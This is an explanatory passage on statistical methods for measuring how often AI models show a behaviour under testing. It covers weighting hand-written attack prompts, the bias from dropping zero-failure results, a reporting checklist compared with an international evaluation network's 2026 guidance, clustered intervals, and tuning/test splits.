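An evaluator can reweight a sample to match the population only if every kind of prompt in the population had some chance of being selected and she knows each kind's share. Neither condition holds for attack prompts that a tester wrote by hand. She can report how often those prompts succeed, but she can't reweight the result to estimate a rate for ordinary users.

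Dropping the zeros creates the opposite problem. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tested models on math problems generated from templates and reported only the template-model combinations with enough observed failures. This restriction makes sense for a study of estimation methods, but an average over the reported combinations would overstate how often the models fail.

### A reporting checklist

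In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Best Practice*, which gives advice to outside evaluators. The network has ten members, including the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Best Practice* concentrates on automated tests of capability and leaves out refusal testing and propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Much of its advice still applies to behavior rates, but a behavior study needs several additions.

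| What to report for a behavior rate | Advice for capability tests from the Network |
|---|---|
| Definition of the behavior, and how the judge treats partial answers | Define precisely what the test measures |
| Estimand: fixed list or population, and the weights | State the scope and what it excludes |
| How the tester made, drew and checked the prompts | Inspect test items where possible; writing new tests is out of scope |
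| Numbers of requests, templates, prompts and samples per prompt | Choose the number of items by power analysis; run and document several trials per item |
| Model version, provider, temperature and safeguards | Record all of these |
| Interval, and the clusters behind it | Report uncertainty; no advice on clusters |
| Prompt-level and sample-level variance | No equivalent |
| Judge's errors, and how many human labels measured them | Validate the judge on a representative sample; consider prediction-powered inference |
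| Blocked, failed and excluded responses | Categorize failures and read transcripts |
| Pilot, stopping rule and any changes after seeing results | Start with small runs, document every change and preregister the plan |

The most important gap is in how to calculate the interval. The Network recommends running several trials per item to reduce uncertainty and reporting standard errors or intervals for the result. An evaluator could do both with ten prompts and 100 samples per prompt, but treat the 1,000 labels as independent and report an interval about a sixth as wide as it should be for new prompts.

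The Network's advice on tuning also applies well to behavior rates. It recommends that evaluators adjust prompts or settings on different data from the data they report. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of items for tuning and 20–30% for the final test, but says the absolute numbers matter more than the percentages. They are crucial for behavior rates because the standard error depends on how many prompts remain for the final estimate. A tester who keeps only 90 of her 360 prompts doubles the standard error from one percentage point to two.

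The Network also wants evaluators to keep full logs of the tested model and the judge. For a behavior study, each label in those logs should include identifiers for its request, template and prompt. If the tester can't publish the text of harmful prompts, she can still publish the labels and identifiers, which let a reader recompute the interval with different clusters.
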